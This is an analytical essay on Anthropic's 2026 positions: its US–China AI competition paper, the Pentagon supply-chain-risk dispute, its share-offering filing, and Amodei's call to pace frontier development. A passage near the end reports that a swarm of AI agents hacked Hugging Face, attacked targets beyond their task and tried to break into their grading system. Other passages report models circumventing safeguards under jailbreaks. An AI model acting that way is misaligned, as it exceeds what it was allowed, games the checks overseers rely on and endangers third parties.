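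Anthropic's evidence against the party includes the use of facial recognition and biometric data in Xinjiang, the hacking of foreign companies and governments, and the Chinese army's purchases of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic also considered what would have happened if a Chinese lab had been the first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws on its own and which Anthropic had released only to selected partners in April. The CCP, it wrote, would have had first access to the model and could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure.

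Jeffrey Ding criticized the paper in his ChinAI newsletter two weeks later, but granted that this point had "some validity". Chinese regulations require some companies to report software flaws to the government, so they might require a lab to share what such a model finds. But a study he quotes found the rules unclear about who must report and which flaws are serious enough to report.

Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts. The first, which it considers the most important, is intelligence, or who has the most capable models. The second is domestic adoption, or how well a country uses AI in its economy and government. The third is global distribution, or whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on. The fourth is resilience, or a country's ability to stay politically stable while AI changes its economy, and Anthropic says little more about it.

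Anthropic objects to calling this competition a "race" because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, whereas it expects an ongoing contest. Yet it uses the word several times, including when it writes that the race for AI leadership "is in large part a race for compute". Some of these uses are harmless, such as "neck-and-neck race" for the situation it wants to avoid. But the paper's urgency depends on something like a finish line, because if the contest has no end, a country that falls behind in 2028 can catch up later. Anthropic wants to "lock in" a lead, and it writes that decisions made in 2026 will determine the future of transformative AI.

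### Two versions of 2028

Anthropic expected transformative AI to have arrived by 2028 and described two ways the competition might then stand.

| | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| American policy | Tighter chip controls and less distillation | Loopholes stay open, and some controls are looser |
| Best models | American models lead by 12 to 24 months, and the lead is growing | American models lead by only a few months |
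| Adoption | American AI spreads quickly at home and abroad | China's economy and army adopt AI faster than America's |
| Sales abroad | Chinese companies compete only in a small group of autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba data centers spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Hacking | Democracies use AI to fix weaknesses in their systems | Chinese hackers reach more critical infrastructure in most countries |

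In the first scenario, China would wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models gained in 2028. Anthropic says this would give democracies "critical breathing room". Amodei had used a similar phrase in the Senate in 2023, when he wanted the time used to impose strict standards on American companies. Anthropic now wanted democracies to use it to set the rules for AI, and expected the lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing on safety, trade and other matters.

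The second scenario is milder than the paper's introduction suggests. In the introduction, Anthropic warns that Chinese companies might overtake America and calls the result an "authoritarian triumph". In the scenario, American models are still slightly better, but China does well because it puts its models to use faster and sells them more cheaply.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic made three requests:

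1. The government should stop Chinese labs from getting American chips through smugglers or foreign data centers, close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, and spend more on enforcement.
2. It should punish large-scale distillation, make clear in law that it is illegal, and help American labs share information about it.
3. It should keep promoting exports of American AI.

The first and third largely repeat what Chhabra told the Senate in December, and the second follows from the accusations Anthropic made in February. None of them is about domestic adoption, although the second scenario depends on China being better at it. There is also no request for safety rules at home, or even for the voluntary tests Chhabra had proposed.

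The case for the first request rests on compute. Anthropic cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The estimate is sound and close to Epoch AI's, but it leaves out the American chips that China buys, smuggles or rents. Anthropic also cited a study's projection that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if controls became stricter. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States had received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. These two ratios may not measure the same things, but they suggest that stricter controls would widen the gap in usable compute less than the comparison with Huawei implies.

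Anthropic added that Chinese labs lacked the revenue and capital to keep up. It was right about revenue, at least for Z.ai, a Beijing company that makes the GLM models. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, reported that Z.ai took in only $105 million in 2025. But investors valued Z.ai at $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 and at about $65 billion by mid-July. Chinese labs can apparently attract capital, though Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round that May, about as much as all of Z.ai was worth in July.

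### How far behind the Chinese models are

In May Anthropic said that the American lead was "at least several months" and that such estimates were uncertain. Researchers usually measure the lead by how long ago an American model first matched the best current Chinese model, and the result depends a good deal on the tests used.

Two weeks before the paper came out, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, performing about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI compared models across five fields, including hacking, software engineering and mathematics. It used a method borrowed from school exams, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solved which tasks. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked as good as American models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests in advance,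 and some were not public, which would have made them harder for a developer to prepare for.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a similar pattern. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The private tests are probably the better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work.

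In July, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in one popular ranking and cost 40 percent less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American officials and AI leaders had taken comfort in a lead of 6 to 12 months, which might now have collapsed. A week later, the British and American testing institutes' joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was less alarming for Washington. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models got through 28.5. In 41 tasks that involved turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, and the best models did so in about 20.

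The frontier models' lead in hacking may still be shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models through most of 2025. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026 on a general index of ability.

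The smallest estimates of the lag are for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another of the company's indexes, designed for comparisons over time. By that measure, the model was 64 days behind American models when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because it is counted from the date American models reached the same level.

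Several of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The difference is small in practice because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A bigger problem is that all the estimates cover only public models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The American lead could be longer than estimated, or shorter if a Chinese lab has a secret model of the kind Amodei fears.

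Even with that uncertainty, Anthropic's target of a 12- to 24-month lead by the end of 2028 looks very ambitious. Suppose the best Chinese model was three months behind in December 2026. For the American lead to reach 12 months, Chinese labs could make no more than 15 months' worth of American progress over the next 24 months. For it to reach 24 months, they could make only three months' worth, which would mean almost stopping. If the gap was really eight months, those limits would be 20 months and eight months. Better enforcement of the chip rules might achieve the 12-month lead. The 24-month lead would need something more drastic, such as American AI that improves itself much faster than its competitors can.

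### Whether there are only two scenarios

These measurements are also relevant to one of Ding's main objections in ChinAI, that the two scenarios are a false choice. In the scenario Anthropic warns about, Chinese models are a few months behind, which is more or less the situation in 2026. In its good scenario, they are at least a year behind. Anthropic doesn't describe what the world would be like if they were eight or ten months behind.

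Ding's own argument is mainly political. He takes AI surveillance seriously but thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression taking hold around the world. He compares the idea with the old American belief that the internet would spread democracy. He quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who point out that the internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran. They see no more reason to expect Chinese networks to make a government repressive unless it has already embraced authoritarianism.

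Anthropic replies, in part, that the scenarios are hypothetical and meant to illustrate what policy can do. It also points out that Chinese surveillance technology has already helped autocrats in other countries stifle dissent. Both sides can be right, because better surveillance can keep an existing dictator in power without turning any democracy into a dictatorship. That would be bad for the people living under the dictator, but it is less than the authoritarian world order that Anthropic describes. Ding could have strengthened his case by sketching other scenarios, which he wrote he would do if he had unlimited time.

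The best reply to him came from a reader of his newsletter, who said he neglects AI that improves itself. If AI can do most of the work of building better AI, a small lead could grow quickly, and outcomes between the two scenarios might not last. Anthropic expects this. It argues that a lab with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and that its models will increasingly help build their own successors. On that view, two scenarios are a reasonable simplification.

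Anthropic predicts that American labs will widen their lead by using AI to build AI. These labs used AI for more and more of their research during 2026, but Chinese models did not fall further behind on the public measures. It may be too early to see the effect, or it may be visible only in private models. Chinese labs can also use AI to build AI, and they can do some of that work with American models.

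### American and Chinese AI in the same products

In its third request, Anthropic assumes that there is an American set of chips, models and services that the world can choose over a Chinese one. Ding calls the idea of an all-American or all-Chinese system "fanciful at best". Perplexity offered a Kimi model and had supported a version of DeepSeek-R1 further trained to remove its censorship. He also mentions SGLang, an open-source program for running AI models, as an example of how much developers depend on work from both countries.

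Anthropic's paper supports him in one respect. It cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia, and it accuses Chinese labs of building on Claude's answers. Anthropic regards these connections as loopholes that the government should close. It says much less about American companies that depend on Chinese models. In May it wrote that businesses were adopting those models more slowly than closed ones and that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves. Moonshot then published the weights of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and by November two House committee chairs were worried about how many American companies used Chinese models.

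Ding therefore describes the industry more accurately. His description is consistent with chip controls, which work because the two countries' systems are connected and China needs American chips more than America needs anything comparable from China. It is a stronger objection to the plan for exports, because a foreign company can combine American chips with a cheap Chinese model and has no obvious reason to choose one country's complete system.

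### Whether a large lead makes AI safer

Anthropic argues that a close race would be dangerous because labs in both countries would rush to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It adds that Chinese labs are less careful than American ones. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. UK AISI and CAISI later reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

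This is a good reason to prefer that Chinese labs not be ahead, but it is not evidence that a larger lead would make American labs more careful. In Anthropic's first scenario, a few American labs lead the world. They would still compete with one another for customers and staff, as Anthropic has competed with OpenAI since 2021, and a two-year lead over China would not relieve that pressure. Amodei had recognized this in January, when he wrote that industry standards and regulation would have to manage the race among companies in democracies.

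In a footnote, Ding wrote that he was not convinced a large American lead would be safer. He quoted a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues, who found that when each team in an AI race knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race more dangerous at low levels of capability but can make it safer at higher levels. This finding gives his view little support, because it concerns the number of teams rather than the size of the leader's advantage.

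Ding's argument about cooperation is stronger. Anthropic says it supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and that such talks are most likely to succeed when America is well ahead. Ding replies that tighter chip controls will undermine the talks, especially if governments one day want to use features built into chips to verify an agreement. An American inspector could learn little from Nvidia's chips about a Chinese lab that had switched to Huawei's. Ding accepts that the controls might be justified despite this harm and asks only that Anthropic acknowledge it. Anthropic did not mention it in the paper and gave no example of a large lead making a rival government more willing to talk.

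### The June essay and its coalition

Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, supplied much of what the May paper had left out. He wrote that AI could not safely be left entirely to either governments or companies, two of the four groups on his January list. He proposed banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stopping the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance. Anthropic released a legislative proposal with the essay. Under the proposal, outside experts would test whether powerful models could be used for cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or speed up these dangers by automating AI research. The government could block a model that failed, just as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe airplane.

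These rules answer part of the safety objection, because they would bind American labs no matter how far behind Chinese labs were. They would also slow American labs somewhat, so adopting them would reduce the American lead.

In the last part of the essay, on geopolitics, Amodei imagines a country with 100 million AI geniuses that assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and science. He writes that a nation even three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He again wants a coalition of democracies that shares chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and denies them to adversaries. As a first step, he endorses two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH.

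The coalition is a more detailed version of the entente he proposed in 2024. Its members would also coordinate their safety rules, share the economic benefits of AI, help one another with job losses and defend one another against hostile AI. Countries that are "less naturally aligned" could join if they met its standards. A new standard would require members to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. The UAE, whose state fund owns part of Anthropic, would probably have to change a lot to qualify.

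This part of the essay does not mention the CCP, and it names China only in a sentence about export controls. Otherwise Amodei writes of adversaries and repressive regimes, as he had in 2024. Anthropic's move toward naming the party was therefore uneven. It named the party most insistently when asking Washington to act against China, in Chhabra's testimony and in the May paper. Amodei used more general terms when describing a coalition he hoped the entire world would eventually join.

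The comparison with swordsmen is based on a three-year gap, a year more than the longest lead Anthropic was aiming for. Amodei does not say how much advantage a lead of a few months would give. He wants staying outside the coalition to become steadily less attractive, but a country that stays out can download a Chinese model about three months behind the best American ones. It would still need chips to run the model on a large scale. Control of the chip supply comes first on Amodei's list for the coalition, and with a lead this short it may be most of what the coalition has to offer.

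## American rivals in the March 2026 memo and the share-offering documents

In January 2026 Amodei ranked the CCP first among the groups that might use AI to seize power, and democracies second. By the end of February he was in open conflict with the American government over how it could use Claude, and had written to his staff that the head of OpenAI was telling "straight up lies". If China had replaced American companies as Anthropic's rival, Anthropic's quarrels with those companies should have mattered less to it by then.

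### The Pentagon's terms

The Pentagon had been a valuable customer. Anthropic says that it was the first frontier AI company to put models on the government's classified networks and that it had supported the military since June 2024. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

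In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (the Trump administration uses the title "Secretary of War") told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which follows the timeline in a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept the term. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

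Amodei had argued a month earlier that existing American law would probably allow a great deal of AI surveillance. On that view, a promise to stay within the law offers little protection against it.

On 27 February Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and said he would designate it a supply chain risk (*The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, 2026). The label lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems on security grounds. Officials usually reserve it for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and CTV News reported that no American company had publicly received it before.

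Hegseth also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said it applied only to customers who used Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Tangermann, in *Dario Amodei Says Trump Is Mad*, wrote that the armed forces were still using Claude in their attacks on Iran.

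### Loyalty and the record on China

The label suggested that Anthropic was as risky as a foreign adversary's company, so Anthropic's record on China was an obvious defense. In his February statement, Amodei pointed to the several hundred million dollars in revenue that the company had given up by cutting off Chinese-owned customers, and to the hacking that it had stopped and blamed on the CCP.

Anthropic's record on China is good evidence that it was not working for Beijing, but the administration had two other complaints. It said that by insisting on its two exceptions, Anthropic was making military policy in place of the government and the American people. An official also told Axios that "you can't trust Claude isn't secretly carrying out Dario's agenda in a classified setting". The record on China answers neither complaint, since a company can be hostile to China and still refuse its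 own government's orders.

That record might not have impressed this administration either, which had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in December, days after Anthropic asked the Senate to prevent them.

The administration was right that elected governments should decide how to fight wars, but Anthropic was refusing to sell on certain terms, and the government could buy from another company, as it did within hours. The designation went further and told the department's contractors not to use Claude in their work for the department. A technology industry group whose members include Nvidia, Anthropic's main opponent on chip exports, wrote to Hegseth that it was concerned about the use of such a label "in response to a procurement dispute".

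### Two courts and two answers

The department had used two legal powers against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the government had violated the company's right to free speech.

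On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law about security in government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems was a national security risk covered by that law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a trade association for the computer and communications industry, called the decision troubling because it left contractors less certain about what might count as a supply chain risk.

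Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to hear the case again. By late October the company had won on one designation and lost on the other, and the Pentagon could still exclude Claude.

### The memo about OpenAI

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. It accepted "any lawful use" but said it had pointed out that domestic surveillance was already unlawful. Amodei wrote a memo to his staff the same day, 27 February, and it leaked to The Information the following week.

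Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and said its purpose was to satisfy employees. He described OpenAI's staff as "gullible" and its supporters as "Twitter morons". Tangermann quotes him as saying that the administration disliked Anthropic because "we haven't donated to Trump" and "we haven't given dictator-style praise to Trump (while Sam has)", referring to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Amodei also thought Anthropic had angered the administration by supporting AI regulation and telling the truth about matters such as job losses.

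Some of this was accurate. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a political committee supporting Trump, and Altman $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. The contract also had the weakness that Amodei suspected. In *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, Nolan (2026) notes that the government has often claimed it can legally buy and analyze commercial data on Americans in bulk. OpenAI later acknowledged that the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and negotiated further restrictions on intelligence agencies' use of its models.

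A poor contract does not prove that Altman was lying, though. The remark about gullible staff was also unfair, because many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's limits. People who had sided with Anthropic in the dispute criticized the memo for that reason.

Amodei apologized on 5 March "for the tone" of the memo. He said he had written it within hours of a chaotic series of announcements and that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He did not say which of the accusations he would withdraw.

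Altman answered indirectly the same day, saying it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Amodei had accused him of flattering a leader as people flatter dictators, and Altman in turn suggested that Anthropic was failing to respect democracy. In his essays, Amodei had used the contrast between democracy and dictatorship mostly against foreign governments, but here he and Altman used it against each other.

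### Five days in February

On 23 February, the day before Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying Claude. Within five days, it had also refused the US government's terms, and Amodei had attacked OpenAI. Anthropic was still treating American companies as rivals when it began to name Chinese ones.

Amodei's January ranking included AI companies only as a group, in fourth place, but his March memo was about one company and one contract. The passages that reporters quoted from it do not mention China. The quoted parts of the July 2025 memo on Gulf money also dealt with other AI companies.

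Two leaked memos are still weak evidence that Amodei worries about OpenAI in private but talks about China in public. The March memo, like the Gulf memo, was about a subject that made American competitors hard to avoid. Employees are also more likely to leak a memo that insults a competitor than a dull one about chip exports.

The episode is more relevant to the race to the top. At first the race worked badly, because Anthropic held out for stricter terms and lost the business to OpenAI. But many users then accused OpenAI of giving in to the administration, and OpenAI added restrictions to its contract. Its reputation with customers and staff gave it a reason to move somewhat closer to Anthropic's position.

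### What Anthropic had to tell investors

A company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its statement on 1 June 2026 and published the full document, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact, or omits one that investors needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake, and its directors and the banks that sell the shares may be liable too. Amodei faces much less legal risk when he writes in an essay that China is a few years from dominating the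 world.

This makes the filing better evidence of past events than an essay is, but it is less useful as a guide to what Anthropic fears most. Lawyers have good reason to list any danger they can think of, because investors find it harder to sue over a risk the company warned them about. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300.

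Readers disagreed about how frank those pages were. Nolan thought they were perhaps the wildest set of risks ever disclosed by a company going public, since Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, complained in the long commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentioned the danger only briefly and played it down. Both can be right, because Nolan compared the filing with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz compared it with how Anthropic usually talks.

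### Competitors in the market

This discussion of the filing relies on published accounts, not the filing's competition section, so it leaves open which companies Anthropic lists there, in what order, and whether any are Chinese.

When Anthropic submitted the draft in June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put the company first in the AI race, ahead of two American rivals, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, and named a third, Google, as a threat to its lead. Amodei had also compared Anthropic with OpenAI in December 2025, when he told Fortune that "maybe even the most likely world" was one in which Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's within a year.

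Mowshowitz reports that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In its May paper, Anthropic had expected the same process to widen America's lead over China. When it addresses investors, as it did in the 2023 fundraising deck, Anthropic writes about one company's lead over the others.

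By the time the filing became public, OpenAI was hurting Anthropic more than any Chinese lab was. Chen (2026), writing in Chinese for Tencent News, describes Anthropic as caught between OpenAI's price cuts and cheap Chinese models. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 at half its previous price. That month, developers on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, spent more in a week on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in two and a half years. Large companies were slower to switch. Among the American businesses tracked by the payments company Ramp, 43.8 percent were still paying Anthropic and 39.8 percent were paying OpenAI.

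Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the second quarter. Mowshowitz considered this disappointing by the company's own standards and thought Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI in particular.

Chinese labs were beginning to compete for the same customers. Businesses often buy Claude through Amazon's cloud because they already have an account there. On 18 September Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, began offering Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same cloud. American officials had said in July that Moonshot used Claude to develop that model. Chen writes that Moonshot had sought up to 30 percent of the revenue in negotiations with cloud companies.

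So there was a real commercial threat from China by late 2026, though OpenAI's was larger and more immediate.

### China among the risk factors

Anthropic discusses China at length in the risk factors. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) lists what the company told investors about China, much of which concerns costs that Anthropic seldom mentions when it lobbies.

In the filing, Anthropic warned that strict AI rules in the United States and other Western countries might let competitors in less regulated places develop and sell products faster. Amodei had accepted this argument in 2025, when the concern was America's lead, and Anthropic now applied it to its own business.

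Anthropic also told investors that third parties had tried to copy its models through distillation. Zhou's summary of the possible consequences first lists Claude becoming less distinctive and competitors offering similar products at lower cost, then copies without Anthropic's safety controls and risks to national security. When Anthropic accused the Chinese labs in February, it treated the copying largely as a security problem. The different emphasis is unsurprising because investors care more about lost sales, but it confirms that Anthropic saw a business interest in stopping distillation.

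In the filing, Anthropic repeated that it had "high confidence" that the Chinese state was behind the hacking campaign of September 2025. This adds a little weight to the accusation, since the company could now face lawsuits if the accusation had no good basis. Anthropic also described the campaign as the first recorded large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention, although its head of threat intelligence had said that people did the hardest part.

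### Export controls as a business risk

Anthropic had spent more than a year asking for tighter export controls. In the filing, it warned that restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment had already affected how suppliers distribute chips globally, and that further changes could alter the price and terms of the computing power it buys. It also warned that new American rules might stop it from serving customers linked to China, which would shrink its market. Anthropic had already imposed much of this customer restriction on itself and had asked the Senate to extend it to other companies.

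These warnings are consistent with the lobbying, since a company can support a policy and still expect it to cost money. The law also required Anthropic to disclose the costs if they were material. But the warnings make it harder to claim that export controls only benefit Anthropic.

The clearest example came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of Anthropic's own models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended all customers' access to both models and restored it after the government lifted the restrictions. The interruption came within three weeks of Fable 5's launch. Sharing some technology with people of certain nationalities can require authorization even inside the United States, which may help explain why export restrictions led Anthropic to cut off its American customers too.

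Anthropic warned that the government could do this again, for longer or to more models. Anthropic had criticized Nvidia's industry for letting chips reach China, but it also had to tell investors that its own measures for complying with export rules had not always worked. It had voluntarily reported violations to the authorities, and other people had got around its controls.

For an investor reading the filing, the American government was at least as serious a risk as the Chinese government. It had directly interrupted Anthropic's business twice in four months, through the Pentagon's designation and the June restrictions. Nolan adds that Anthropic saw a risk of "significant reputational harm" from the Pentagon dispute however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. She also lists possible nationalization among the political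 risks.

### Foreign shareholders

Zhou's summary mentions foreign investors mainly in connection with data. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 requires Anthropic to restrict, and sometimes refuse, access to certain data for investors, suppliers and employees in China or with certain ties to it. The rule applies to a short list of "countries of concern" that does not include Qatar or the UAE, so it treats their state funds, which own shares in Anthropic, differently from Chinese investors.

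Shareholders' influence depends on the voting rules, which the filing sets out on its cover. A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders will hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally chooses a majority of the board. Anthropic's main business partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

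These rules support Amodei's claim in July 2025 that Gulf money would be "purely financial", at least on voting. A fund from Abu Dhabi cannot outvote the founders, and neither can Amazon or Google. The rules do not address the soft power he also worried about. The same cover page gives Anthropic's legal purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", without mentioning America, democracies or any rival.

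## The autumn 2026 call for a slowdown that keeps China behind

On 12 September 2026, six weeks before Anthropic published its registration statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole AI industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that companies were improving their models faster than they could make them safe (Amodei, 2026). He also asked the US government to do more to hold China back. He had said since 2023 that a lead over other countries would leave time for safety, and he now thought the industry should use that lead.

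The two requests seem to conflict, since a country that slows its own companies makes it easier for others to catch up. Amodei answers that American labs should slow down only as far as their lead allows, while the government lengthens that lead by slowing Chinese labs.

### Why Amodei changed his mind about speed

In the essay, Amodei says a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He considers the models of 2026 an almost endless source of evidence about how AI goes wrong.

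He was more open to slowing down in 2023 than this suggests. He told the Senate then that strict safety tests might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary. But that slowdown would have been a side effect of testing, whereas in 2026 slowing down was itself his goal.

He gives two reasons for the change. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He thinks this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

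His other reason was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task without being asked to. Some sacrificed themselves for the group, and they tried to break into the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

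Amodei also faced pressure from his own staff. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) starts its timeline on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and announced that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Amodei published his essay four days later. Within nine hours, rival lab leaders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it.

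### The three steps

Amodei calls his plan "pacing" and says it does not mean halting the training of models. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organization METR, the kind of lasting access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
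2. Frontier labs in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need the government's help with some of this, for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

A lab that slowed down alone could lose customers to its competitors, but if all the labs agreed to slow down together, Amodei writes, none would have to sacrifice its commercial advantage. He had complained in his 2025 memo on Gulf money that nobody had stopped AI companies from racing to the bottom, and he proposed this agreement as a way to stop them.

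American law can bind OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic, but it cannot make DeepSeek or Moonshot slow down. Unless governments reach an agreement, Chinese labs will carry on as fast as they can, so American labs can slow down only as much as their lead allows.

### How a lead pays for a slowdown

In a hostile article, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) quotes the sentences in which Amodei connects a slowdown with keeping China behind. Amodei writes that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, "chiefly the Chinese Communist Party". He thinks that if American companies slow down by more than that, Chinese projects will pull ahead and run the loss-of-control risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". If the Chinese projects kept control of their AI, he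 thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

To lengthen the lead, Amodei wants Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling, unauthorized distillation and the remote use of data centers outside China. He also wants AI companies to improve their security. Anthropic had been asking for most of this since 2025, and in November the Commerce Department restricted much of the remote access.

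A made-up example shows how chip controls would let the slowdown last longer. Suppose American labs are three months ahead, and both countries' labs are moving at the same speed. If the Americans cut their speed by half and the Chinese do not, the lead lasts six months. In that time the Americans make three months' worth of progress, so they delay dangerous AI by three months, the length of their original lead. If chip controls slowed the Chinese labs to three-quarters of their original speed, the lead would last a year and the delay would be six months. If the controls slowed them by half, the lead would never run out.

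Amodei writes that "even an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. That is longer than the estimated lead over China, which ranged in 2026 from about two months to about eight. In May, Anthropic had set a target of a 12- to 24-month lead, which would provide roughly the time he wants, but the target was for 2028.

The two timelines also fit together poorly. He feared a disastrous swarm within 6 to 12 months, but expected the measures against China to widen the American lead over three to five years. Under his own rule, American labs could therefore slow down only a little in the period that worried him most, unless China also slowed down.

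The rule would also be hard to apply, because nobody knows exactly how long the lead is. Estimates depend on which tests are used, and they leave out secret models. A lab could cite the lowest estimate to justify going faster, or the highest to justify taking more time for safety.

Chinese labs might slow down without any agreement. *America First*, a Substack essay, asks whether the United States could control the pace of AI alone and argues that only one country can produce a frontier model. It points out that the need to coordinate with Beijing depends on the idea that China might otherwise overtake America. In February, Anthropic had given a reason to doubt that China could, when it attributed much of the Chinese labs' progress to distillation. If it was right, those labs would have less to copy when American labs slowed down. A lab that mainly copies can stay close behind for years,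 but it would need other strengths to pull ahead, as Amodei now feared Chinese projects might.

### The wait between models

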